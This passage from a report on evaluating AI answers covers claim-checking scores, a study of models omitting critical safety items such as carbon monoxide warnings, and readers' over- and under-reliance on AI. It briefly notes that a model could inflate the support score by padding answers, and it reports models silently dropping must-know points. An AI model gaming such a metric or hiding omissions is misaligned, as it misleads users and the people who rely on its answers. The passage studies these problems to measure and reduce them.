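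The formula adds up support without dividing by the number of claims, so the score does not measure density, despite its name, and a model could raise it by writing more. Suppose each supported claim has a support of 1 and the five answers agree. A text with five claims, all supported, scores tanh(1) ≈ 0.76, while a text with twenty claims, only ten of them supported, scores tanh(2) ≈ 0.96.

In a test on 200 AI answers, the part of the score based on web evidence had an AUC of 0.47 for detecting false answers, no better than guessing. The full score had an AUC of 0.535. The check took an average of 17 to 26 seconds per answer, which is slow for a chat but acceptable for a hospital memo.

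Even a perfect claim-checking tool would not reveal an omission. It could correctly mark all thirty claims in the triage memo as verified, and a board member might then assume that the memo is complete.

### Asking what was left out

The simplest aid is to tell the model to disclose what it leaves out. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested this with 100 everyday questions, each with an answer key listing two or three critical items. In one, a user with an attached garage asks where to run a generator out of the rain, so the answer needs to warn about carbon monoxide. Two AI judges checked each item separately, the approach that worked best in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Cahyono counted an item as missing only if both judges agreed.

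Each assistant's saved notes described the user as anxious and fond of short answers, and the user asked the assistant to keep things simple. An additional instruction required the assistant to include anything that could change the user's decision and to say so if it left out details. The table shows the share of answers that missed at least one critical item.

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
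|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47% | 31% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 37% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 26% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23% | 13% |

The instruction worked much better at getting models to disclose omissions. The share of answers that left out a critical item without any sign of it fell to between 2% and 8% for every model, including a drop from 54% to 5% for Gemini. The user would usually learn that something was missing, but would still have to find out what it was.

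Cahyono also had models list one to three must-know points before seeing the user's profile, then write the answer. In four of the five models, this restored more content than the instruction did. The method resembles having a reader write a list before the memo, but here the model writes the list, which adds a step.

These results concern the answers, not what people do after reading them. The user also wanted short answers, which gave the models a reason to omit things. If a model leaves children out of the triage memo because it never considered them, telling it to disclose omissions will not help. Before the model writes anything, the board could ask in a separate chat for a list of must-know points, but that list may have the same gap.

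### The cost of too much doubt

Readers can also be too suspicious, which can lead them to reject correct answers. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines underreliance as failing at a task by not relying on a model when relying on it was the only way to succeed. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people working alone were wrong and Sonnet was right on 15.5% of all questions.

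General warnings may make readers more doubtful without directing that doubt at the errors. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Spearing and colleagues in which warnings that AI can be wrong lowered people's overall trust but not their reliance on particular misleading articles. They also cite work by Altay and Gilardi, who found that labelling headlines as AI-generated made people think them less accurate, even when they were true or written by humans. Zhang and colleagues found no such penalty in their own experiment. True texts labelled as AI averaged 6.70 for truth, compared with 5.78 for unlabelled ones, though the topics differed.

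People may also stop paying attention to a warning they see every day. Kelley and colleagues advise against repeating vague warnings because respondents disliked them. The ratio of people who marked a phrase as helpful or likeable to those who marked it the opposite way was 1.5 for "AI can make mistakes" and 4 for "Verify the results". These ratings measure what people like, not whether they keep reading the warnings or check the answers. Some respondents also wanted to know how to check.

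Whether a warning is worthwhile depends on how common gaps are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose 30 of 100 memos have a critical gap, and a warning makes readers send back an extra 20% of those 30 and an extra 10% of the 70 sound ones. Readers then catch 6 more memos with gaps and delay 7 more sound ones, which is worthwhile if missing a gap does much more harm than a delay. If only 5 memos have a gap, the same warning leads readers to catch 1 more and delay 9.5 more sound ones on average. That may still be worthwhile for software that triages sick children, but probably not for a memo on office chairs.
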